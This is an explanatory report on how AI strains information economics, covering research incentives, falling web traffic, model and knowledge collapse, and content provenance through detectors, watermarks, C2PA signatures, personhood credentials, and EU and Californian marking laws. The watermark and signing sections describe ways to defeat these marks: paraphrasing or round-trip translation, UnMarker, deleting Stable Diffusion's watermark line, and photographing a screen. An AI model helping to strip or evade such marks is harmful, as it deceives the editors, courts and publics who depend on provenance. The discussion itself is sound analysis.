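In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that market prices cannot fully reflect information that costs money to gather. If prices did, anyone could learn the information free by looking at them. Nobody would then pay to gather it, and it would never reach prices.

Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110 and trades at $100. Research costing $1,000 shows that the true value is $110. Each investor who does the research buys 500 shares, and each of these purchases raises the price by 50 cents. They all pay the final price. Once 16 investors have bought, the price is $108 and each makes $2 a share, or $1,000, which just covers the research. A seventeenth would lose money. The price therefore stops $2 short of the true value, and that gap pays for the research. Other investors cannot infer the true value from the rise alone, because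 people also buy shares for unrelated reasons.

AI could raise or lower the price. If AI halves the cost of research to $500, 18 investors do the research and the price reaches $109. But if AI lets copiers work out each researcher's conclusion and take half of her trade, she can buy only 250 shares. She then needs a gap of $4 to recover her $1,000, so only 12 investors do the research and the price stops at $106.

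An investor can profit from what she finds before anyone else knows it, while a newspaper has to publish its findings to earn anything from them. But people also pay newspapers for commentary and crosswords, and governments and donors fund some reporting without expecting a profit. The paradox therefore applies most directly to commercial outlets whose readers arrive by searching for a single fact.

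For example, an article costs a newspaper £2,200 to report and gets 50,000 visits, half of them from search engines. At 5p a visit in advertising, it earns £2,500. If AI answers replace 40 per cent of the visits from search, the article earns £2,000 and the newspaper loses £200. If the newspaper stops covering such stories, AI has no reporting on them to summarize.

### What happened to clicks and page views

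The 40 per cent in this example comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. The researchers repeated each search in April to see whether Google showed an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. On visits to pages with one, they clicked on an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time and on a link inside the summary 1 per cent of the time, a total of 9 per cent.

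In *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, Thubron treats the summaries as the cause of the difference in clicks and notes that Google has long denied that they take clicks from websites. But Pew did not assign summaries to searches at random. Google showed them for 53 per cent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 per cent of searches with one or two. Part of the difference would probably exist without AI, because someone who types "Facebook" wants to visit a website, while someone who asks when a war ended may never have needed to click.

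Even if AI summaries caused the whole difference in clicks between searches with and without them, they would have reduced total clicks by only about 7 per cent at the time, because 18 per cent of searches produced a summary. If every search produced one, the loss would approach 40 per cent.

In January 2026, an annual report by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, included newer figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 websites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. At Pew's rates, AI summaries could explain the whole fall only if they had spread to another four-fifths of the relevant searches. Other causes probably contributed. November 2024 had an American presidential election, which brings news sites extra readers, and Google also changes how it ranks pages.

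Wikipedia's human page views were roughly 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to October 2025 figures cited by Pew Research Center. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, first noticed unusually high traffic that looked human. Much of it came from bots designed to evade detection, and the decline emerged after the foundation reclassified its March to August traffic, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The foundation named AI search and social platforms as likely causes. It fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

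Views of many popular Wikipedia articles had been falling since the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* documents the fall but excludes the mobile site, so some of it comes from readers switching to phones. A follow-up, *Wikipedia pageviews still in decline*, suggests search rankings and social media as further explanations. An 8 per cent fall in one year could therefore reflect both this older trend and AI.

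The evidence that AI caused a decline is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of those sites served Russian and Chinese users, who had limited access to ChatGPT. A general loss of interest in such forums should have reduced activity on those sites too.

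The decline does not prove that programmers stopped sharing what they know. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats or company wikis. Even so, a solution in a private chat is no use to a stranger with the same problem. If the chat was with a chatbot, the company that runs it may be able to train on the conversation, but its competitors and the public cannot see it.

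### How much new text AI writes

In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web. It ran a detector on 65,000 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In Graphite's tests the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles and missed 0.6 per cent of AI ones. Correcting for both errors lowers an estimate of 50 per cent by only about 2 points. The choice of pages affects the estimate more, because the archive includes many pages that hardly anyone reads and lacks those of many publishers that block its crawler.

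Newspapers use AI less. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-written. Detector errors matter more when the share is this low. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human articles, the true share would be about 8 per cent. If its error rate were 4.2 per cent, like that of Graphite's detector, the true share would be about 5 per cent.

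*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an estimate that language models had modified 22.5 per cent of the content of computer science abstracts. The same method gave a figure of 2.4 per cent for abstracts from before ChatGPT, and that figure is probably mostly error.

None of these figures measures how much original information has disappeared. A reporter may spend a week on interviews and then have AI write the article from her notes, and a person can rewrite someone else's story without AI and add no new information.

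### Model collapse

AI-written text could also harm future models that learn from it. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of language models, each on text produced by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degeneration "model collapse".

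Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly writes a new text of the same length. The rare word has a 37 per cent chance of being left out. If it is, a model trained on the new text cannot learn it. More rare words vanish with each generation, while common words survive.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss using Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and a simple model that chooses each word based mainly on the two before it. Each generation of the model learned from the previous one's output, in some cases mixed with sentences from the book.

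| Training text in each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% from the book | 49% |
| 30% from the book | 75% |
| 50% from the book | 86% |
| All text from earlier generations, including the original | 100% |

The last row is consistent with a 2024 finding by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models avoid collapse if developers add synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it. The models in Le's experiment still got slightly worse. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 1.3 on unseen sentences from the book, compared with 7.7 when they learned only from the previous model's output.

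Filtering the synthetic text can speed up the loss. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on other text. When Le kept the half of the model's output that it rated most likely, 5 per cent of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half.

Developers can avoid this kind of collapse because they can store old text indefinitely. An archive does not help with facts that change, however, so keeping models current requires someone to find out what has changed. Le also taught OPT-125m where 2,000 invented people lived and moved 40 per cent of them to new cities between generations. When 30 per cent of the training text was fresh and each model built on the one before, the models named an outdated city for 21 per cent of the people. With entirely fresh text, they did so for at most 3 per cent.

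All these models are tiny by current standards, and AI companies select and test synthetic data in ways the experiments did not include. The results show how collapse can happen, but not that it will happen to commercial models.

### Asking a model or finding out

Le also worked out who would supply the fresh text if people could ask a model instead. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and finding out for oneself always gives the right answer but costs 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. Asking a model is free, so it is the better choice if the model is right more than 70 per cent of the time. People then switch to asking and mostly repeat its answers, so later models are trained on fewer fresh facts and become less accurate. Below 70 per cent, people go back to finding out for themselves. The model's accuracy settles at exactly 70 per cent, which leaves people no better off than they were without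 it.

This resembles the Grossman-Stiglitz result, with a chatbot's answer in place of the share price. If 5 per cent of facts change between one model and the next, about 12 per cent of the training text must be fresh to keep accuracy at 70 per cent.

The conclusion that nobody gains depends on everyone needing the same effort to learn things for themselves. In a simulation where that effort varied from 0 to 0.6 between people, the average benefit rose from 0.70 to 0.84, and the gains went to those who found learning hardest. When people could check an answer with an effort of 0.05 and looked the fact up themselves if it was wrong, the average reached 0.93. Le has not tested any of this with real users.

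### Knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a more alarming conclusion with a similar argument. They distinguish general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge about one person's situation. In an example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can tolerate. She usually learns both at once, and her learning adds a little to general knowledge. If an AI adviser recommends a portfolio tailored to her, she has less reason to study and contributes less to general knowledge without noticing.

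In simplified notation, general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

next stock = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (stock + contributions) + change)

Here "change" is the rate at which old knowledge becomes obsolete. If it is 0.05 and people contribute 1 unit each period, a stock of knowledge of 4 units stays constant. If AI leads people to halve their contributions, the stock falls to about 2.9 units and stays there.

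The stock of general knowledge collapses only if people keep reducing their effort to learn as it falls. They might, because learning about one's own case is less useful without the general knowledge to interpret it. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, the stock can shrink to nothing when it starts low enough, and it does so from any starting point when AI advice is accurate enough.

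Even when the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice eventually makes people worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain in accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider whether regulators should make AI recommendations less precise. Helping people share general knowledge more effectively is a more attractive remedy because it always raises welfare in the model.

The paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured the elasticity it relies on. A value above 4 would be very high, since economists usually estimate that a 1 per cent change in pay alters hours worked by well under 1 per cent, although effort spent on learning may respond more. Kallel and El Louadi add that licensing rules and the risk of being sued give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning even when AI answers well.

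The model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge of its own, which is already false in some fields. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of proteins that biologists now study. In an extension of the model where AI does add general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, whereas in real life older people can pass on what they have learned.

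AI that pools people's knowledge might improve or harm learning. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) that a single global system cannot reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly on what people believe, but that separate systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve it.

Kallel and El Louadi identify a useful test of the theory. If it is right, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn. But models have become much better at programming even as Stack Overflow has declined. The effect may take longer to appear. Programming may also be unusually safe because developers can test code by running it, unlike a claim about a mayor's relatives, and train the next model on the result.

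### When careful work looks like quick work

Even if people still want original work, they may stop paying extra for it when they cannot recognize it. Cao calls this value collapse. A buyer checks how someone produced a piece of work only if

chance of telling the two kinds apart × difference in value ≥ cost of checking

Suppose a magazine values a thoroughly researched article at $1,000 and a quick AI-written one at $500. If an editor's inspection has a 60 per cent chance of telling them apart, it gains the magazine $300 on average, so it is worth doing at a cost of $200. If AI articles start to look better and the chance drops to 30 per cent, inspection gains only $150 and the editor stops. With equal numbers of each kind, she then pays the average value of $750 for every article. A writer who needs $800 to cover her research gives up, which lowers the average value and so the price, and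 writers with lower costs then leave too.

Cao sorts professions by how far this has gone. Doctors still review AI-written notes because errors can harm patients, and lawyers keep checking because courts punish those who don't. In academic publishing, there are now more submissions than reviewers have time to read. YouTube requires labels on realistic AI videos, but the label does not reduce a video's audience or advertising income.

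This evidence shows that checking has become harder, but it does not show that careful producers are leaving. For example, about a fifth of the reports of security flaws sent to the software project cURL in 2025 were AI-generated, and only around 5 per cent of all reports were valid, so the maintainer considered ending cash rewards. Ending them would hurt honest researchers, but Cao does not say how many have stopped looking for flaws.

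The argument also assumes that buyers judge each item separately, but a magazine can hire a writer whose earlier articles held up, and readers can subscribe to a paper they have trusted for years. Newcomers have no such record, so they have the most to lose. Cao accepts that replacing costly human work may be efficient where AI output is as good, but argues that research is different because later researchers and models build on it.

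### Can licensing and cheaper reporting fill the gap?

AI companies already pay some publishers. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. That would not make up for the revenue lost if a large share of readers left. Small newspapers have less bargaining power, because an AI company loses little by doing without any one of them.

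Publishers could demand more if courts ruled that AI companies need permission, but American judges have disagreed with one another. In February 2025 one ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. That June another held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books. A third judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors could win such cases with evidence that AI-written books reduce sales of the authors' books.

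Even if publishers won all their copyright cases against AI companies, some uses of their reporting would still go unpaid, because copyright protects wording, not facts. If a newspaper reveals that the mayor's brother-in-law won a road contract, an AI assistant can generally report this in its own words without owing the newspaper anything. A licence to search new articles as they appear would support reporting more directly than a one-off payment for an archive.

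AI can also make reporting cheaper. In the earlier example, if software that reads agendas and transcribes meetings cut the cost of the article from £2,200 to £1,500, the paper would make a profit again on £2,000 of income. The saving would be smaller for investigations that depend on winning a source's trust or visiting a building site.

AI's own discoveries are most convincing where a computer or a laboratory can check them, as with mathematical proofs and protein structures. Computers and laboratories can rarely check local news. A resident could ask an assistant, instead of relying on a newspaper, to search the council's agenda for suspicious contracts, but the assistant can search only what the council has published. Somebody would still have to request the missing documents and ask the mayor to explain them.

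## Proving where content comes from and who is a person

Suppose a resident sends the local newspaper a photograph of a muddy track where the mayor's brother-in-law should have built a road, and the mayor says AI made it. The newspaper receives hundreds of pictures every day, so the editor wants a faster check than sending a reporter to look, and she has three options. Detection software estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it. A watermark check looks for a hidden mark that some AI generators put into everything they make. A signature check looks for a cryptographic record that the phone attached when the resident took the photograph.

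### Detection when fakes are rare

Developers train a detector on many genuine and AI-made pictures, and it learns differences such as the faint noise that a camera sensor leaves. It then scores each new picture, and the editor decides how high a score must be to trigger an alarm.

Suppose the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both genuine and fake pictures. The newspaper receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 (1 per cent) are fake. The detector flags 95 of the fakes, but it also flags 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 genuine pictures. Only 95 of the 590 flagged pictures, or about 16 per cent, are fake. If the detector flags the photograph of the track, the photograph is still probably genuine.

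| Share of pictures that are fake | Alarms that are correct | Cleared pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

The last row may be realistic for social media. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Fakes are probably much rarer among the photographs people send to insurers or courts, so most of the same detector's alarms there would be false.

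The editor can require a higher score before she treats a picture as fake. If the detector then catches 60 of the 100 fakes, misses the other 40 and wrongly flags one genuine picture in a thousand, about 86 per cent of the pictures it flags are fake.

### Recent tests of people and software

People do little better than guessing when they try to tell AI-made content from real content. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged real and AI-made images in an online quiz and were right 62 per cent of the time. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies of images, audio, video and text and found an average accuracy of about 56 per cent, which was not reliably better than chance.

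Farid told WBUR (2025) that people in his studies could no longer reliably recognize fake still images or voices, and that he expected the same to be true of video within a year. By June 2026 he was doubting his own abilities (PYMNTS, *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities*, 2026). In a test by the security company Doppel, only 8 per cent of people noticed that an AI agent was calling them (CBS News, *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, 2026). Doppel sells protection against such calls, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

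Software detects fakes better than people do, but it does much worse on new material than on the collections its developers used. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard measure than in earlier tests. The best commercial products were right about 78 per cent of the time on video, 82 per cent on images and 89 per cent on audio. If 1 per cent of the editor's pictures were fake, and a detector was right 82 per cent of the time on both real and fake ones, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

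When the US committee on evidence rules met in October 2026, OpenAI's policy adviser Shira Anderson said she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI images in future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not tell the latest models' output from authentic material, and that this output now cost almost nothing to make. Both companies have a reason to favour marking content at its source, because they have invested in it, but Farid has similar doubts.

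### Watermarks in pictures and text

An image watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to see. Google's SynthID is the best known, and OpenAI adopted it for images in 2026. The pattern can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026).

If the editor finds a watermark in the photograph of the track, she has good evidence that somebody used AI on it. But the resident may have used an AI tool only to remove a passer-by. The mayor's supporters could also run the resident's genuine photograph through such a tool, post the watermarked copy and claim that the original was fake. If the editor finds no watermark, she learns little, because many generators don't add one.

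Text has no pixels, so a developer has to hide the pattern in the choice of words. In a simple version that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the previous word determine which half of the vocabulary counts as green at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Someone writing without the model would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. A watermarked text might contain 140, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts.

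The evidence weakens quickly when someone rewrites the text. If they replace half the words, the count of green words falls to about 120, which chance would produce in roughly one text in 350. A teacher who checked 350 honest essays could therefore expect to accuse one innocent student. Short texts also give weak evidence, because at least 14 words out of 20 would be green by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Infostart notes that translating a text into another language and back, or rewriting it with a model on one's own computer, practically removes the pattern.

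Image watermarks are harder to remove, but it can be done. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, which removes watermarks without knowing how they work. It cut the detection rate of even the most robust scheme they tested to 43 per cent. A forger can avoid having to remove a watermark by using a model that he runs himself. An early version of the free image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark, but users could turn it off by deleting one line of code. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from such sources.

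### Signing the photograph

Signing gives honest photographers a way to show where a picture came from, rather than trying to catch every fake. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Google's Pixel 10 phones support it, according to Goldman (2025), and AI Frontiers explains how a phone creates the C2PA record. The photograph of the track would go through four steps.

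1. The phone computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel and on details such as the time. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified, and stores the result in the file.
3. If the resident crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program records the crop, computes a new hash and adds its own signature. The file now contains an edit history.
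4. The editor's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the certificate comes from a company on a list of trusted signers.

If everything matches, the file has not changed since the last signature. The mayor would then have to explain how a forger got a Pixel phone to sign a fake. A judge could weigh the record alongside testimony about who handled the file.

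A forger can get a phone to certify a fake by displaying an AI-made picture on a good monitor and photographing it. The phone correctly certifies that it took a photograph, but does not verify the subject. Sony tries to prevent this on some cameras by recording depth, since a screen is flat and a real scene usually is not. A forger may also find a flaw in the device. In September 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon camera to obtain a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those for genuine photographs.

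More often, the record is lost because it is stored in the file's metadata, which a screenshot or an upload to social media can delete. For this reason, OpenAI uses both watermarks and metadata. OpenAI says in its announcement, quoted by TechYes, that a watermark survives a screenshot better, while metadata can carry more information.

Wider use of signatures would make unsigned pictures less credible, even genuine ones. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 pictures are fake. If no fake carries a valid signature and phones sign 10 per cent of the genuine pictures, about 1 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake. If phones sign 90 per cent, only 990 genuine pictures remain unsigned alongside the 100 fakes, so about 9 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake. The editor would be right to treat unsigned pictures with more suspicion, but this would disadvantage people with old phones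 and witnesses who deleted the metadata to protect themselves.

### What happens to labels on social media

Most people will never inspect a file, so they depend on platforms to read the marks and show a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. In a larger audit reported the same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30 per cent of them. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms have since come under legal and public pressure to do better.

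In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, still found gaps in how Meta labels AI-made content. One case concerned a fake video of a Scottish politician making a statement about refugees. Meta had not labelled it because the uploader had not said it was AI-made, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). Relying on uploaders to disclose AI use works worst when they mean to deceive. The board also asked Meta to make C2PA information clearly visible to users, according to TechYes.

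Viewers can overlook or misunderstand a label. Chakrabarti's *AI Labels Don’t Tell Consumers Whether An Ad’s Claims Are Real* describes three Sora videos that showed police pepper-spraying protesters and drew millions of views in October 2025. They carried visible watermarks, but NewsGuard found users citing the videos as evidence that the events had happened. Chakrabarti, who works on advertising labels at Meta, adds that an advertisement with a decorative AI background can get the same label as one with an entirely made-up testimonial.

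Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more believable. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe other false headlines without warnings. If platforms label 30 per cent of AI videos, some viewers may assume the unlabelled 70 per cent are real.

### The marking duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output, including text, so that software can recognize it. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave existing products more time. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), generators that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones by 2 December. The extra time has run out, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per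 cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026) reports that the law exempts spelling correction and basic photo editing, and that companies need not mark what their systems made before 2 August. The law does not prescribe a marking method, but a voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Under the code, companies should generally use at least two machine-readable layers for everything except text, such as a signed record and a watermark, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July. Companies that don't follow it have to show that their own methods meet the law.

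Businesses and public bodies must also put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written road story without a label if the editor checks it. A resident acting as a private individual also has no duty to label a deepfake of the mayor.

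Enforcement is just beginning. Dagens PS reports that the Swedish telecoms regulator's mandate to check the marking lasts only until 31 December 2026. The regulator then merges into a new agency whose instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video but not text. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that leave out the disclosure. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give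 owners the option of a signed record.

The European marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to those who supply the generators, not to the platforms where the output ends up. The Californian amendment addresses that gap. Neither law can reach a forger whose own computer already has a model that doesn't mark its output.

Text watermarking has drawn the most opposition. After Anthropic explained in August how it would watermark Claude's text, Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that the EU was responding to a threat that had never materialized, and that the burden would fall on people who use AI properly. His second point has some support, because the mark stays intact when someone asks a chatbot to improve her English and pastes in the result, while a cheat who rewrites half the words will largely escape detection. His claim about the threat is less convincing for images and voices, given the frauds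 at Arup and Fideuram, though those fraudsters were unlikely to choose tools that marked their output.

### One person, one account

None of these methods shows how many people are behind a set of accounts. An agency that receives 20,000 comments wants to know whether 20,000 people support them, and it cannot learn that from a signed photograph or an unmarked letter. Proof of personhood lets an account holder show that she is a real person with only one account, without revealing who she is.

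*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes how a credential could prove that someone is a real person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that the applicant is real and has no credential yet, then certifies a secret number stored on her phone. When she comments on the air rules, her phone sends the agency a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a valid credential without revealing the secret number or her name.

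The phone also computes a code from her secret and the agency's name. The code is the same every time she contacts that agency, so the agency could tell if a second comment came from the same person. A newspaper's website would get a different code, so the newspaper and the agency could not combine their records to follow her.

The first check is the hardest. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identification, and an issuer that relies on passports or identity cards excludes many of them. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead scans people's irises and has enrolled more than ten million people. To stop anyone from enrolling twice, such a system must compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. If two different people's scans match one time in a trillion, the billionth person to enrol has a 0.1 per cent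 chance of being turned away by mistake.

Scanning irises also raises a privacy problem, because a person cannot replace her eyes if somebody steals the data. World says it does not keep the images, but Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting them in March 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data in 2025.

A credential shows that a person exists, but not that she wrote the comment, because she could lend it to an AI agent or sell its use. Requiring credentials would still make a large fraud more expensive. The American broadband industry's 2017 campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments and cost $4.2 million. If each comment had required a different person's credential, and people had rented theirs out for $5, the campaign would have needed 8.5 million accomplices and cost more than $42 million.

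### Who would hold the keys

The developer of a watermark decides who can run its detector. If anyone can, a forger can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, but if only a few organizations can, everyone else has to trust their results. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains that most people cannot access the detectors that Europe's promise of transparency relies on. Google and OpenAI have released public checking tools, which helps, but each company still controls how its tool works and how many checks a person can make.

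Whoever keeps the list of trusted signers controls which signatures are trusted. If a small camera maker is not on the list, photographs from its cameras look suspicious. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok joined them in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). These companies have the expertise and reach to make a standard work, but some also sell the AI generators that created the need for it.

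A record of where a picture came from can expose the person who took it. If the resident works for the mayor's brother-in-law, the time, place and type of phone recorded in the file might be enough to identify her. The human rights group WITNESS and the consultancy Digital Medusa urged the European Commission in October 2026 not to use C2PA for managing copyright, because they feared for people's privacy and anonymity. Letting photographers choose which details to include would reduce the danger, though the editor would have less to check whenever they left one out.

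A government or company that issued personhood credentials would have even more power, because it could refuse or cancel a critic's credential and so shut them out of every service that required one. Adler and his colleagues therefore want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. But if ten issuers each give a person one credential and the agency accepts them all, that person can comment ten times. To prevent that, the issuers would have to compare their records, which would restore much of the central control that having several issuers was supposed to avoid.

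## From separate failures to societal-scale risk

A forged video can pervert one court case and a cloned voice can cost one bank millions of euros, while other courts and banks carry on as before. Several writers nevertheless argue that such failures could add up to a societal-scale risk, meaning a risk of harm to whole societies or to humanity. Harari's warning about institutions made of words is one example. The arguments differ, but most of them use some of these premises:

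1. AI damages several shared information systems at the same time.
2. The systems depend on one another, so damage to one weakens the others.
3. Damage happens faster than people can correct it.
4. A society that cannot agree on basic facts cannot manage other dangers, such as pandemics, wars and AI itself.

Together, these claims imply that AI could endanger a society even if no single failure did, but each claim needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about arguments for human extinction, in which evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

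### Damage in several systems at once

Courts, banks and newsrooms have all had to deal with false AI content, but there is much less evidence that they now do their jobs worse. Few of the federal judges surveyed in 2026 had seen a deepfake challenge, and share prices soon recovered from the fake Pentagon picture. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will help with covert propaganda, reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-made pictures and video exaggerating Iran's military strength during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel. This is evidence that many fakes were circulating, but it doesn't show how they affected public debate.

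Researchers could test the premise by tracking how often courts reverse judgments because of false evidence, how closely share prices follow company results, and how much voters know about their own councils. The premise would be wrong if these measures held steady as AI use grew.

The timing of failures matters as well as their number. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of four systems has a 5 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail in the same year about once in 160,000 years. Now suppose a new AI tool gives each system a 50 per cent chance of failing in one year out of 50, and the chance in other years is about 4 per cent. Each system still fails 5 per cent of the time overall, but all four now fail together about once in 800 years. Correlated errors among advisers who use the same model have a similar effect.

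### Failures that spread

*Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* (Jalli, 2025) compares false information to a shock that passes from one bank to the next. In 2017, false stories and hate speech on Facebook helped justify attacks on the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Facebook later banned the military's accounts, and the junta responded by blocking the platform, which was civilians' main means of communication. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, false rumours about identity checks at shelters discouraged vulnerable people from going there, and officials had to spend time rebutting them.

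Neither case needed generative AI. Jalli also chose examples in which the harm spread, so they cannot show how often it does.

Links between institutions can also stop a failure. Local authorities ended the Pentagon scare, opposing lawyers expose invented cases, and a bank's records can disprove a forged contract. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls such links neutral because they carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. The paper adds that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government polices AI-made content to protect public debate, it also gains power over what citizens can find out.

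Most of the best-documented failures so far, including the Fideuram fraud, did not spread to a second institution. If failures in general seldom spread, the premise that they can add up to a societal-scale risk would be doubtful.

### Correction that comes too late

Slow correction does not by itself lead to collapse. Suppose 100 false records enter a system each month and people correct half of the outstanding ones in the same period. The number of uncorrected records settles at 200. It settles higher if false records produce others, as when a news agency repeats a television channel's mistake. If the copying rate is the number of new false records that each uncorrected one produces in a month, then

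uncorrected records in the long run = new records per month ÷ (correction rate − copying rate)

| Copying rate per month | Uncorrected records in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 or more | Keeps growing |

A runaway failure requires errors to multiply at least as fast as people remove them. Correction can take minutes, as when the AP disowned a false tweet that hackers had posted from its account, or months, as with the invented cases in an English extradition file. Courts seem to copy errors rarely, judging by how seldom later rulings mention the invented case *Varghese*, but several news outlets quickly repeated the false tariff headline.

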